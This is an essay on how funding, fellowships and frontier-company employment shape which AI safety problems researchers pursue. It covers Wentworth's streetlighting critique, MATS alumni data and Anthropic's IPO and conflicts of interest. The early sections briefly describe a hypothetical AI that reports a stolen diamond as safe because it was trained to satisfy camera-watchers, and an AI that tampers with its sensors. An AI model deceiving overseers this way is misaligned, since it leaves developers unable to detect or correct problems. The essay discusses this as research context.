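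In December 2024 John Wentworth, who favours mathematical approaches to making AI safe, argued that this had already happened. He began *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) with the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thought the large majority of AI safety researchers were *streetlighting*, by which he meant working on problems that were easy to make progress on rather than those that might decide whether humanity survives.

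He mostly took this for granted and referred doubters to other posts, because arguing against every research programme would have taken hundreds of pages. He wanted to explain how the field had got there. That meant guessing what other researchers were thinking, and he apologised to them in advance for being unfair.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagined two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief takes it and holds a photograph of it up to the security camera. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but if its developers trained it to give answers that look right to people watching the camera, it will tell them the diamond is safe. Bob works on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue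 opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

After a few months Alice understands the problem much better and correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere. She moves to technical governance, which covers the engineering that laws and treaties depend on, such as ways to check how much computing power a company is using. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see that he has produced something, but it is hard to measure whether his work makes human extinction less likely.

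Wentworth argues that companies choose between theories in a similar way, and he illustrates this with an invented story. Sam, the head of an AI company, wants to build AGI first but also needs a safety strategy, so he consults two experts, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks that making AI safe is very hard and incompatible with a race. Paul's view, read loosely, might allow that racing is sometimes good. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favourable to racing than what Paul believes. The names clearly refer to Sam Altman, Yudkowsky and Christiano, but Wentworth offered no record of a company choosing its theory like this. Even so, a reviewer who rejected about 80% of the post agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to think the problem is easy.

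Wentworth didn't think selection explained everything, because he saw even individual newcomers drifting towards easier problems. His third character, Carol, also studies how to get an AI to report what it knows. She notices that if the AI can tamper with its sensors, its developers may never see that anything is wrong, so they can't fix the problem by trial and error or train the AI to stop. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, but she can't see where to begin, so she flinches and goes back to something easier.

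Carol may later tell herself that her simpler version will be useful progress, or that it will help make near-term AI safe enough to solve the harder version. Wentworth thought that she usually doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because her friends act as though it is. If somebody argues her out of one justification, she will find another. Wentworth mentioned a workshop on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where players had to plan a whole level before making a move. They apparently made the same mistake consistently, assuming away the difficult part and saying the level would be impossible otherwise.

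He mostly blamed recruitment. Student groups linked to effective altruism had been the main way into the field, and he thought they attracted fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who didn't know enough to see how to start on the hardest problems. He wanted people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

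### How far selection could go

The effect that Wentworth attributes to Alice and Bob can occur even if nobody flinches from hard topics. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard topics and 50 choose tractable ones. In each round of funding, those on hard topics each have a 20% chance of producing a result that gets them funded again, compared with 60% for those on tractable topics. Anyone without a result leaves.

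| | Hard topics | Tractable topics | Share on tractable topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 18 | 90% |

All 100 may be equally talented, and the funder hasn't tried to favour either kind of work.

This can repeat if the survivors become mentors. Suppose the next 100 newcomers choose topics in the same proportions as the available mentors, with 90 picking tractable topics and 10 picking hard ones. After two more rounds, about 32 of the 90 remain, and most likely none of the 10. Someone who joins then might reasonably assume that the field had examined the hard topics and found them unpromising.

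Patience weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the funder waits for two rounds and keeps anyone who has had at least one result, 18 of the original 50 people on hard topics stay instead of 2. So do 42 of those on tractable topics, so 70% of the people who remain work on tractable topics. A more patient funder also has to support many more people who produce nothing for a long time, and can't tell at first which of them will succeed.

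The arithmetic does not establish which topics matter. The funder is right to let people leave the hard topics if those topics are hopeless, but doing so is disastrous if they are essential. Wentworth acknowledged that under his model the easy topics could be the right ones.

### The replies

The most direct objection is that choosing tractable work is often correct, because someone who can make no progress on the most important problem does no good by spending ten years on it. The reviewer who rejected most of the post argued that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation, though he agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem. Another critic questioned whether Alice should have given up so soon. Nobody has proved that her problem or Bob's is unsolvable, and researchers often stop at the first apparent obstacle.

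Leo Gao, another researcher, thought Wentworth was holding AI safety to an unusually high standard. In many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Gao compared Wentworth's post to the attitude of older AI researchers who believed that neural networks only imitated language on the surface and were not a step towards real intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing how reliably language models improve as they grow. Few of those researchers would now say neural networks have made no progress.

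Gao's comparison shows that work which looks shallow can turn out to be the right approach, so Wentworth may be wrong about the topics he dismisses. But it also shows that a whole field can neglect its most important ideas because they are unfashionable, which is close to Wentworth's own argument.

Wentworth answered that he worried less about the amount of poor work than about the most popular work being poor. He made an exception for *interpretability*, which tries to work out what is happening inside an AI system. He thought interpretability would plausibly be on course to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. His judgement that the field was failing therefore depended partly on his timeline for AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could agree with him about every research topic and still think the field is in reasonable shape.

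Some readers said that Wentworth had his facts wrong. The reviewer quoted above listed the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows among several things he could have checked. The review gave no figures, but an error here would matter because Wentworth blamed the whole problem on recruits who weren't good enough. Others doubted that raw technical ability was what the field lacked. One thought that hard problems need people who can stay confused for years, as Einstein did in the decade between his first idea about relativity and his theory. Such people are hard to fund because for years they may look like people who are making no progress.

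Wentworth's critics thought he had overlooked a problem that theorists face. A mathematician who works for years without testing anything against reality can produce elegant theorems that have nothing to do with AI. Tractable topics often let researchers find out that they are wrong. Bob's experiments may be trivial, but he learns something when they fail.

The complaint about the post's tone was also about its method. One reviewer called the post "armchair psychologizing" about why the author's opponents failed to agree with him. If every defence of Carol's research counts as a rationalisation, nothing she says can show that Wentworth is wrong. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, replied with a parody in which a researcher called John can either engage carefully with other people's work or dismiss it provocatively. He chooses to dismiss it, which doesn't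 require him to leave his armchair. Another reader suspected that the post had got its 328 points on LessWrong by being provocative, which would mean that selection also affects which posts become popular.

People who know the field disagreed about whether anyone like Carol exists. One doubted it, because pointing out a new difficulty earns a researcher respect. Another insisted that a few years earlier people had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard, and that they had to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work. A fourth thought about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem, but that those he didn't know were probably worse. These estimates are weak evidence, since each person judged usefulness by their own theory of what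 will make AI safe.

In January 2026, LessWrong users revisited the post in their annual review of older work. One reviewer, who had paid it little attention at first, now found its discussion of flinching and its criticism of recruitment insightful. The reviewer still disagreed that researchers should always work directly on the biggest problem, and thought that those with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity.

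### Why interpretability is popular

In another forum discussion, participants tried to explain why so many people work on interpretability. One suggestion was that companies have a reason to pay for it over other safety research, because understanding a model might help them improve it.

A researcher who often makes the streetlighting argument thought this was unnecessary. As far as he knew, nobody had used interpretability to make a major contribution to AI capabilities. He thought interpretability was popular because people could define a project clearly, make progress and quickly find out whether it had worked. He called the neglected alternatives "utterly soul grinding".

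Others pointed to career prospects. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of neural networks, learn skills that also qualify them for very well-paid engineering jobs, and AI companies know how to judge their work. A newcomer can therefore take up interpretability knowing that the time won't be wasted if a career in safety doesn't work out. One sceptic agreed that newcomers might think this way, but doubted that Google DeepMind ran its interpretability programme in the hope of moving people into ordinary product work. People who already liked machine learning may also have chosen interpretability because it was the most familiar part of AI safety.

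All these explanations predict that interpretability will be popular, so its popularity doesn't favour any one of them. Knowing where interpretability researchers go next would help. If many of them move to product teams, that would support the career explanation. If they stay in safety but rarely change topic, quick feedback would seem more important. The public records of fellowship alumni don't include what each person worked on, so nobody outside the programmes can make this comparison.

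### Who gets into a fellowship

The selection that Wentworth describes starts when fellowships choose whom to admit, before anyone gets a result. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. In the track for experimental research, a language model scored applicants against a rubric, and research skills made up half of the total score.

MATS then adjusted the research score for relevance. Applicants whose experience directly matched their chosen projects kept their full score, those from a neighbouring area kept 85% of it, and those from a distant one kept 60%. A physicist who earned 90 out of 100 for research skills, but whose experience counted as distant, would drop to 54. That would lower the physicist's overall score by 18 points, which could easily decide whether a mentor sees the application.

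A twelve-week mentoring programme has good reason to prefer applicants who can start straight away. MATS also runs a separate theory track, and the published formula covers only the experimental track. But if Wentworth is right that outsiders with a broad technical education are most likely to make progress on the hard problems, this preference works against them.

Mentors have even more influence than the formula, because they make the final choice and look for people who will work on their own topics. The number of newcomers a topic can take in therefore depends on how many mentors it has. One physics doctoral student who read Wentworth's post said that their only lead was to apply to MATS, and feared that doing so would probably put them under the streetlight. Another reader advised the student not to let the existing field influence them too much and to think the problem through with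 other physicists, which might well be better for the research but is unpaid.

### What happens to fellows afterwards

MATS says that by early 2026, 446 people had been through the programme and about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. About 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field, such as Apollo Research. These figures come from an advertisement for the next programme, but they still help to check how strong Wentworth's effect could be.

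Suppose 100 fellows started out evenly divided between hard and tractable topics, and 20 later left the field. Even if all 20 had been working on hard topics, 30 fellows would remain on hard topics and 50 on tractable ones, so the tractable share would rise from 50% to only 62.5%. Departures on this scale can't by themselves turn an even split into a large majority. If streetlighting is as common as Wentworth thinks, most of it must come from people who change topic and stay, as Alice did, or who choose a tractable topic from the start. The figures on who stays don't measure either of these.

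Many fellows go on to an extension, which is closer to a second round of funding. MATS tracked the 36 people who did one after its spring 2024 programme. Three-quarters had published something, counting blog posts and code. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. But only two people (6%) were at a technical safety organisation, while a third were doing independent research and 17% had not yet found a job.

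Independent researchers usually have to apply for another grant before long, and they need results to show from the last one. Selection by visible results would therefore be strongest for people like these twelve. MATS didn't report how many of them worked on hard topics or whether they later moved to easier ones.

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a larger survey. MATS warned that people with successful careers were more likely to reply and treated the results as an upper bound on its effect. Respondents mostly credited the programme with greater skill (32 mentions), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skill. That is fair if one groups the CV, connections and reference, which total 75 mentions, although skill was the most common single answer.

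That result is consistent with a selection effect in which fellows get jobs partly because the right people can vouch for them. But alumni of most professional programmes would probably give similar answers, so it may not reflect anything specific to AI safety.

The survey's figures on employers are harder to use. In the most recent group, all 18 respondents are listed as working at a frontier AI company, and 94% of them are also listed as working at an AI safety organisation. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or somebody has miscoded the answers. The written summary gives a lower figure for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more of each group. The survey is therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many fellows join frontier companies.

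A separate analysis covered 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. Its author reviewed their profiles with AI tools, so the results didn't depend on who answered a survey. About one in eight had already done another fellowship, and about one in nine went on to another. Most therefore need a job or a grant next, rather than a second fellowship. About the same share of alumni stayed in AI safety as MATS reports, which surprised some readers. The author judged by eye who counted as still in the field, without a formal definition, and called the results directional.

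### What employers want

Employers may favour tractable topics too, even if they have no opinion about which topics matter. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations strongly preferred what MATS calls *Iterators*, people who can quickly run experiments within an established line of research. They wanted fewer *Connectors*, who create new lines of research, because a typical organisation starts with one Connector and then hires others to carry out that person's ideas.

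A new graduate who wants a job is therefore better off showing skill at an existing kind of research than spending a year on an original idea that might fail. This matches Wentworth's account of Bob, but the interviewees gave a more practical reason. Organisations are short of senior people who can supervise, and each can look after only a few juniors. Organisations can't risk hiring the wrong person, so they look for someone who needs little help and has already worked with a colleague they trust.

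In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), Ryan Kidd of MATS named research management as another substantial bottleneck. Research managers need to be familiar with safety research, have management experience and get on with people. A research manager might help several researchers persist with a difficult topic but would be named on few papers. If the field rewards visible results, it will probably produce too few managers as well as too few theorists.

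Most of the technical organisations expected to want more Connectors within two years, because AI would do much of the day-to-day experimenting. If they are right, part of the advantage of tractable topics could disappear. When an AI can produce Bob's results in an afternoon, those results will no longer show an employer that Bob is worth hiring. But these are forecasts by 23 people, and MATS summarised its impressions of their answers rather than counting them. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, the interviewer replied that nobody had formally checked, though he thought it had been broadly right.

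Advertised jobs seem to be moving towards testing AI systems. The builder of a website that tracks AI safety vacancies reported rapid growth in jobs that involve evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses (known as *red teaming*) and preparing for dangerous capabilities. People in these jobs investigate clear questions, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, or what an AI agent does when allowed to run commands on a computer. Employers wanted people who could build the tests and were less interested in speculation about the distant future.

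Wentworth's model predicts that work like evaluation will grow, because it gives quick and visible results. But companies and governments also need to know whether an AI model is safe to release, so they would want evaluators even if the field had no bias towards easy problems. The report gave no counts, and its author was promoting the website. He also found it hard to decide which jobs counted as safety, and observed that employers were replacing that label with more specific titles, so some of the apparent growth may be old jobs under new names.

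### What would have happened anyway

These figures don't measure what fellowships change. A placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two had published the response rate for the surveys behind their claims.

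The programmes have mostly judged how much they help by asking their alumni. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, a figure that combines a weak claim with a stronger one. About 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into the research, so MATS may partly be measuring how well it chooses fellows rather than how much it helps them.

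Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, is more confident. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one of its grantmakers argues that such programmes have had "large and predictable effects" on the people now working in the field. The grantmaker works on the team that funds these programmes and so has a professional interest in the conclusion. Coefficient Giving has reportedly carried out detailed internal studies of MATS but has not published them.

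The auditor suggested comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should be about equally able, because selection is imprecise near the cut-off. In one informal check on 60 junior researchers, a senior colleague had initially rated the two who later did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average". If those who just got in were much more likely than those who just missed out to be working on AI safety eighteen months later, the fellowship would be part of the reason. A single group of fellows would probably be too small, so several programmes would have to combine their records.

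Others proposed going further and admitting some of the best applicants by lottery. A director of MATS objected that AGI was probably only a few years away, so the programme couldn't risk taking weaker fellows even once, and that mentors, who are unpaid, would refuse to work with people they hadn't chosen. These may be fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't change who gets in. Here short timelines are used as a reason not to collect evidence, much as they are used as a reason not to wait for peer review.

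A comparison like this could also test Wentworth's argument if the programmes recorded what each applicant wanted to work on, what each fellow was working on a year later, and who had received another grant. If people with hard topics left or switched more often than equally able people with tractable ones, that would be good evidence for selection. Wentworth would still have to show that the hard topics were the important ones.

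### How many end up making AI more capable

Some fellows leave safety research to help build more powerful AI. The skills that make a research topic attractive to a frontier company could also lead people to make this move.

Estimates of how many alumni do capabilities work differ. In its 2024 alumni report, MATS named three. Two of them mentioned *pretraining* at Anthropic, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, and the third was helping start-ups that were meant to improve safety. Only one of the three had answered in time to be included in the report's statistics, in which the share was 1.4%. In the analysis of nine fellowships, about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Someone at MATS has since said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, which would mean about 11% of those two groups work in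 capabilities.

These numbers have different denominators, and all depend on a judgement about which jobs count. A safety team at a frontier company may do research that also improves the product. Someone at a start-up that sells tests for AI agents may be doing safety research or product work. The 4.5% figure excludes everyone on a safety team, so it would miss people with safety job titles whose work mostly helps the company sell its models.

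Defenders of the programmes say it would be acceptable even if a much larger share of participants went on to make AI more capable. If 10,000 people were making AI more capable and 1,000 were making it safer, a programme that added 500 to each group would lower the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This assumes that each new person matters about as much as those already in their group. A critic replied that some safety research makes AI easier to sell without solving the problems that will matter when it is far more capable than people. If so, some of the 500 added to the safety group should be counted among those making AI more capable.

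### MIRI's retreat from theory

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, is an example of a whole research group changing direction. It pioneered *agent foundations*, which tries to describe mathematically how a goal-directed mind would reason and what would make its goals stable. Wentworth wants more work of a similar kind. By the time he wrote his post, MIRI had "essentially declared defeat", in the words of a researcher it had once supported. It now campaigns for a halt to AI development.

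MIRI's path resembles Alice's. It worked on a hard problem for years, concluded that it wouldn't solve the problem in time and moved to policy. Poor results and a belief that little time was left explain the change better than money does, since an institute looking for easy grants would hardly have chosen to campaign against the companies that other safety researchers work with.

MIRI's poor results are only weak evidence that the mathematics is hopeless. The researcher it had supported blamed the institute as well as the problem, describing MIRI as a badly organised echo chamber that was too proud to learn from earlier work. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that the problem could be solved in the time available, and a 20% chance that MIRI would solve it if so, MIRI's failure should lower the first estimate to about 44%.

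According to the same researcher, many people seem to have drawn the much stronger conclusion from MIRI's defeat that any approach of this kind was doomed. Others found MIRI's pessimism so discouraging that they decided to assume it was wrong and work on something else. Both reactions would make it harder to find people to work on the theory, whatever its merits. A newcomer who avoids agent foundations because MIRI gave up on it is deferring to MIRI, just as someone who took it up in 2016 because Yudkowsky worked on it was deferring to him.

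## Taking a job at a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies have far more applicants for their safety teams than they can hire, and some members of the AI safety community worry that Anthropic in particular has taken too much of the field's talent. Other members fund Anthropic, own its shares or have close friends there. Community members disagree about whether safety researchers should work for such a company and whether these ties keep people from criticising it.

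### Arguments for joining

In January 2025 a researcher who had just accepted an offer from a frontier company published *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post based on conversations with many people. It lists access as one reason to join, since some experiments need unreleased models or huge amounts of computing power. Insiders also have a shorter route to influence, because their manager's job includes making the case for their ideas, while outsiders have to hope that somebody at the company reads their idea, believes it and changes a system because of it. This matters more if AGI is close, because outside ideas may not reach the company in time.

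Joining could also help if the company is more careful than its rivals, which is the usual argument for working at Anthropic. The researcher pointed out that this can't be true of every company.

Skills, reputation and pay are further reasons to take these jobs. Savings let people take risks later, and may be worth more than usual if AI is about to make human work obsolete. A reader replied that money and status were the main reasons people took these jobs, and that it would be nice to be "clear-eyed about this". The reader still thought it reasonable to want such a job.

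### Arguments against

Another forum writer advises every software engineer who asks against working at a frontier company. The companies mainly produce more capable AI, and in the writer's view none is on track to control AI that is smarter than people. Their safety research often helps them sell their products, as when training models on human feedback led to a breakthrough for commercial chatbots. It can also give them an excuse to keep building larger models, which critics call *safetywashing*.

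Some people plan to join so they can raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong. The same writer doubted this would work. Companies will probably keep the most important evidence for senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. There may also never be a single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders.

The January 2025 post accepted some of these worries and added that most promising lines of safety research began outside the companies, and that changing a whole company is much harder than changing one's own team. Many safety staff, some very senior, left OpenAI in spring 2024 because they had lost confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority. But OpenAI's employees had helped Sam Altman return as chief executive in 2023, so staff have some power when most of them want the same thing.

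The decision also depends on what would happen if a researcher turned the job down. Suppose she would do 2 units of good at the company, but an extra employee speeds up AI enough to do 1 unit of harm. If the job would otherwise stay empty, joining adds 1 unit. If the company would instead hire someone who does 1.5 units of good and the same harm, joining adds only 0.5. She should then prefer a non-profit where she could do 0.8 units of good.

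If the harm is 3 units instead of 1, a recruit who fills a place that would otherwise stay empty does 1 unit of damage overall. If she replaces another candidate, she still does 0.5 units of good, because the harm happens either way. Critics therefore can't argue both that a recruit is easy to replace and that she speeds up AI by joining. The calculation leaves out what the other candidate does instead, which is hard to predict.

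80,000 Hours took a middle position in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), with the overall view that "it's complicated". The article updated one from the previous year because events since then had made 80,000 Hours more worried about these jobs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* rejects even safety roles at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because research on inspecting and aligning models also helps companies turn them into products.

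### Why Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Two of Anthropic's best-known recruits came from Open Philanthropy. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, explained his reasons for joining in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He thinks a competitive company can make safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, attract staff by behaving responsibly and tell the world what its models are doing. He doesn't think AI companies are racing only because they fear one another. He expects Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out, since many of them don't want to slow down anyway.

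Karnofsky also had a personal reason for joining Anthropic. A non-profit can offer neutrality, but he is married to Anthropic's president, so nobody would regard him as neutral wherever he worked. He doesn't think everyone who cares about safety should join Anthropic. As a rough rule, he suggested that eight or nine out of ten talented, safety-minded people choosing between AI companies should go to the most responsible one, and the rest to companies that need them more.

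Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI Yudkowsky had criticised, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its AI to behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote that Anthropic might cause this, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence yet. He joined because he thought that the work suited him unusually well and that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

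One reader found the post incredible because it seemed to make a complete case against the job and then conclude the opposite. The reader thought Carlsmith knew "deep down" that taking it was wrong. Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. The available evidence better supports this second explanation, since he set out each objection along with his reply. But Carlsmith also admitted he was wary of any argument for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a similar point from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who said the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly.

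### Hoping to be hired

Jobs at frontier AI companies could reduce criticism of those companies in four ways. People may hold back because they hope to be hired, own shares or have friends who work at the company. They may also stop disagreeing with the company once they work there.

The hope of being hired could affect the most people, because many want these jobs and they pay very well. Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic's concentration of talent might damage, among other things, people's willingness to speak out against the company. This is evidence of a motive, but nobody in these discussions named a person who had withheld criticism to protect a job application.

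Carlsmith's case is weak evidence against the effect. He had published high estimates of the danger from AI for years before Anthropic hired him. But Anthropic's leaders also say AI is dangerous, so his estimates were hardly criticism of the company. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic often hired people who had criticised its specific decisions, or if applicants were as critical in the year before applying as similar people who never applied.

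### Holding shares

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites company filings showing that employees held about 1.8 billion options and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.91, so each option was worth about $80 at the offering.

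*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a reported total of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees. That is about $44 million each, consistent with the average of more than $40 million in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026). Early employees own much of this. Fore puts the number of people with more than $100 million at 400 or more. An estimate that Cameron cites puts it at 600, with at most 2,800 employees having over $10 million, so the typical employee has far less than the average.

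The sums have also grown quickly. In July 2025, Karnofsky's interviewer guessed that Karnofsky's family had a stake worth tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. At the offering price, the seven founders' stakes averaged about $20 billion. Karnofsky called the worry about bias "totally legitimate" and told listeners not to trust him. He said he had never cared about money but did not expect anyone to take his word for it.

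A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe, and he could lose a great deal of money by saying so. Carlsmith had planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he could still be tempted by money he didn't need.

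Shares can also give people a reason to stay. They usually *vest* in stages, meaning that employees come to own them one portion at a time, so someone who has lost faith in the company may wait for the next portion before leaving. Employees can still leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he forfeited shares by resigning from Anthropic, but one resignation isn't enough to tell how many others stayed for the money.

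Anthropic has tried to give some power to people with no financial stake in the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members should be "financially disinterested" can generally appoint a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If he is right, the people who would lose the most from a fall in the share price have the final say.

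The January 2025 post described shares as less of a problem at companies such as Google, because employees can sell them on the stock market. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Selling would make them less dependent on the share price. If those who sell are then no more critical of the company than similar colleagues who keep their shares, that would suggest that owning shares has little effect on what employees say.

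### Donations that depend on the share price

Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the promises as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the founders will give or to whom. Anthropic has also pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. When employees donate shares, the company adds shares of its own.

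The value of all this depends on the share price. The table uses the number of shares the founders and employees held before the offering.

| Share price | Founders' 80% pledge | Employees' options and awards |
|---|---|---|
| About $59 (last private price) | $79 billion | About $165 billion |
| $83 (offering) | $112 billion | About $235 billion |
| $97 (end of first day) | $131 billion | About $275 billion |

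*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. A $6 fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the founders' pledge by about $8 billion. Much of the money may go to global health, animals or other causes, but AI safety is a small field. If it received 1% of the founders' pledge at the offering price, it would get about $1.1 billion, roughly twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by Justen's count.

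Safety charities could therefore come to depend on Anthropic's share price even if they own no shares. Suppose a research group gets half its income from Anthropic employees who each give a fixed number of shares a year. If the price falls by 40%, the group loses a fifth of its income. The company's matching gifts would lose value at the same time, and so would the savings of employees who might otherwise have made up the difference.

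A critical report from a small research group would hardly move the share price of Anthropic, a company worth over a trillion dollars, so the group would be unlikely to lose money directly. It would have more reason to fear offending the Anthropic employees who donate to it. Moskovitz accepted that his own funding decisions had had this kind of effect.

New donors could also make the field more independent. A group that offended Moskovitz and Tuna used to have few other funders to turn to. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on one funder, and he expected medium-sized donors to matter a lot. Hundreds of Anthropic employees would probably disagree about which groups deserve money, but a fall in Anthropic's value would make them all poorer at once.

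Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake to a non-profit so they would not profit from it personally. This removes one conflict of interest, but the non-profit will still have less to give away if Anthropic does badly.

### Friends and colleagues

Transformer's reporting showed that people at different companies are often friends. Karnofsky said he knew Anthropic's founders extremely well, and considered this an advantage in judging whether to trust them. It probably is, since friends see how someone behaves over many years. But people are also reluctant to embarrass their friends in public, and an outsider can't tell which effect is stronger.

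If friendship silences people, those with close friends at Anthropic should criticise it less than people with similar opinions and no friends there. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. The idea would be less plausible if the two groups were equally critical, or if friends of Anthropic's staff criticised the company more harshly because they knew more.

Colleagues can also change what people believe. The January 2025 post warned recruits that their views would probably drift towards those of the people around them, perhaps without their noticing. Carlsmith thought he was more worried about losing control of AI than the typical Anthropic employee. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company, but would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right.

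If working together changes employees' opinions, conflict-of-interest rules and anonymous surveys would not reveal it, because the employees are not hiding anything. Employees might also agree with one another because the company hired people who already did. To separate these explanations, someone would have to record recruits' opinions before they started and again two years later, and do the same for people who had turned down similar offers. If both groups changed by the same amount, working together would not be the cause. Carlsmith's published views from before he joined offer a starting point, though for only one person.

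The departures of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 are some evidence against a strong effect. Many of those who left had worked closely with colleagues for years and still came to distrust the company's leaders. Those who stayed may have changed their minds, or may never have disagreed.

### A dispute over Anthropic's trustworthiness

On 28 November 2025, Mikhail Samin argued in a LessWrong post that nobody should trust Anthropic unless it changed its governance. He accused the company of breaking its word about not pushing AI capabilities forward and of misleading people about a proposed AI law. He asked its staff to consider either stopping work on more capable AI or pressing for stronger governance, and asked people considering non-safety jobs there to examine the evidence first.

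Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, wrote one of the most critical replies. He agreed that there was a good deal of evidence that Anthropic had done "various shady things", and that somebody should collect it. But he thought the post was written to lower people's trust in Anthropic rather than to work out what was going on there. He asked what standard Samin was using, since a company could be untrustworthy compared with an ideal institution and still be more trustworthy than other AI companies.

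Samin asked for examples of unfairness, and Ngo cited a claim that Anthropic was as focused on selling products as OpenAI. That might be true in the sense that both sell products, but Ngo wanted to know how the companies compared on staff numbers, executives' time and computing power. Samin replied that a simple conclusion can still be true.

Ngo had also declared his interests. He was friends with the founders of a biotechnology company that Samin had criticised earlier, and with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, another target of Samin's criticism. He had recently donated to Lightcone, and he added to his comment that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. These declarations help readers judge his objections to Samin's earlier posts, but explain little about his defence of Anthropic. Someone with most of his money in OpenAI would, if anything, gain from damage to Anthropic, its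 main rival, unless the criticism frightened investors away from AI companies in general.

The discussion soon turned to the people involved. Ngo noted that Samin and another critic he distrusted were both Russian, and wondered whether life in Russia had taught them to assume bad faith from those in power. Samin called this an attack on his ethnic origin. Other readers wanted to return to Anthropic's conduct. One argued that if a company had made explicit statements and then violated them, a critic's motives were no evidence of whether it would keep its next promise.

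Some participants found common ground. One commenter suggested that Anthropic's leaders might be using their persuasiveness and private information to convince staff that everything served the company's mission. Another thought coordinated deception was extremely implausible, partly because so many employees had left OpenAI in protest at similar behaviour. This commenter instead expected ordinary failures, such as biased beliefs, self-serving accounts of events and neglected tasks. Samin said this was closer to what he believed.

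Carlsmith had already discussed some of the same complaints in his post about joining Anthropic. He thought there was some evidence that early investors believed the company had promised not to push the frontier, and that making and breaking such a promise would be bad. He also criticised its past use of secret agreements that stopped former staff from disparaging it. He and one of the company's harshest critics therefore agreed on several facts but drew different conclusions about whether to work there.

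Ngo conceded that by demanding careful standards, he was making criticism harder, because critics would face the stress of justifying themselves to him. He did not know how to balance this against the harm done by careless accusations. The same tradeoff applies to all such disputes.

### How much open criticism shows

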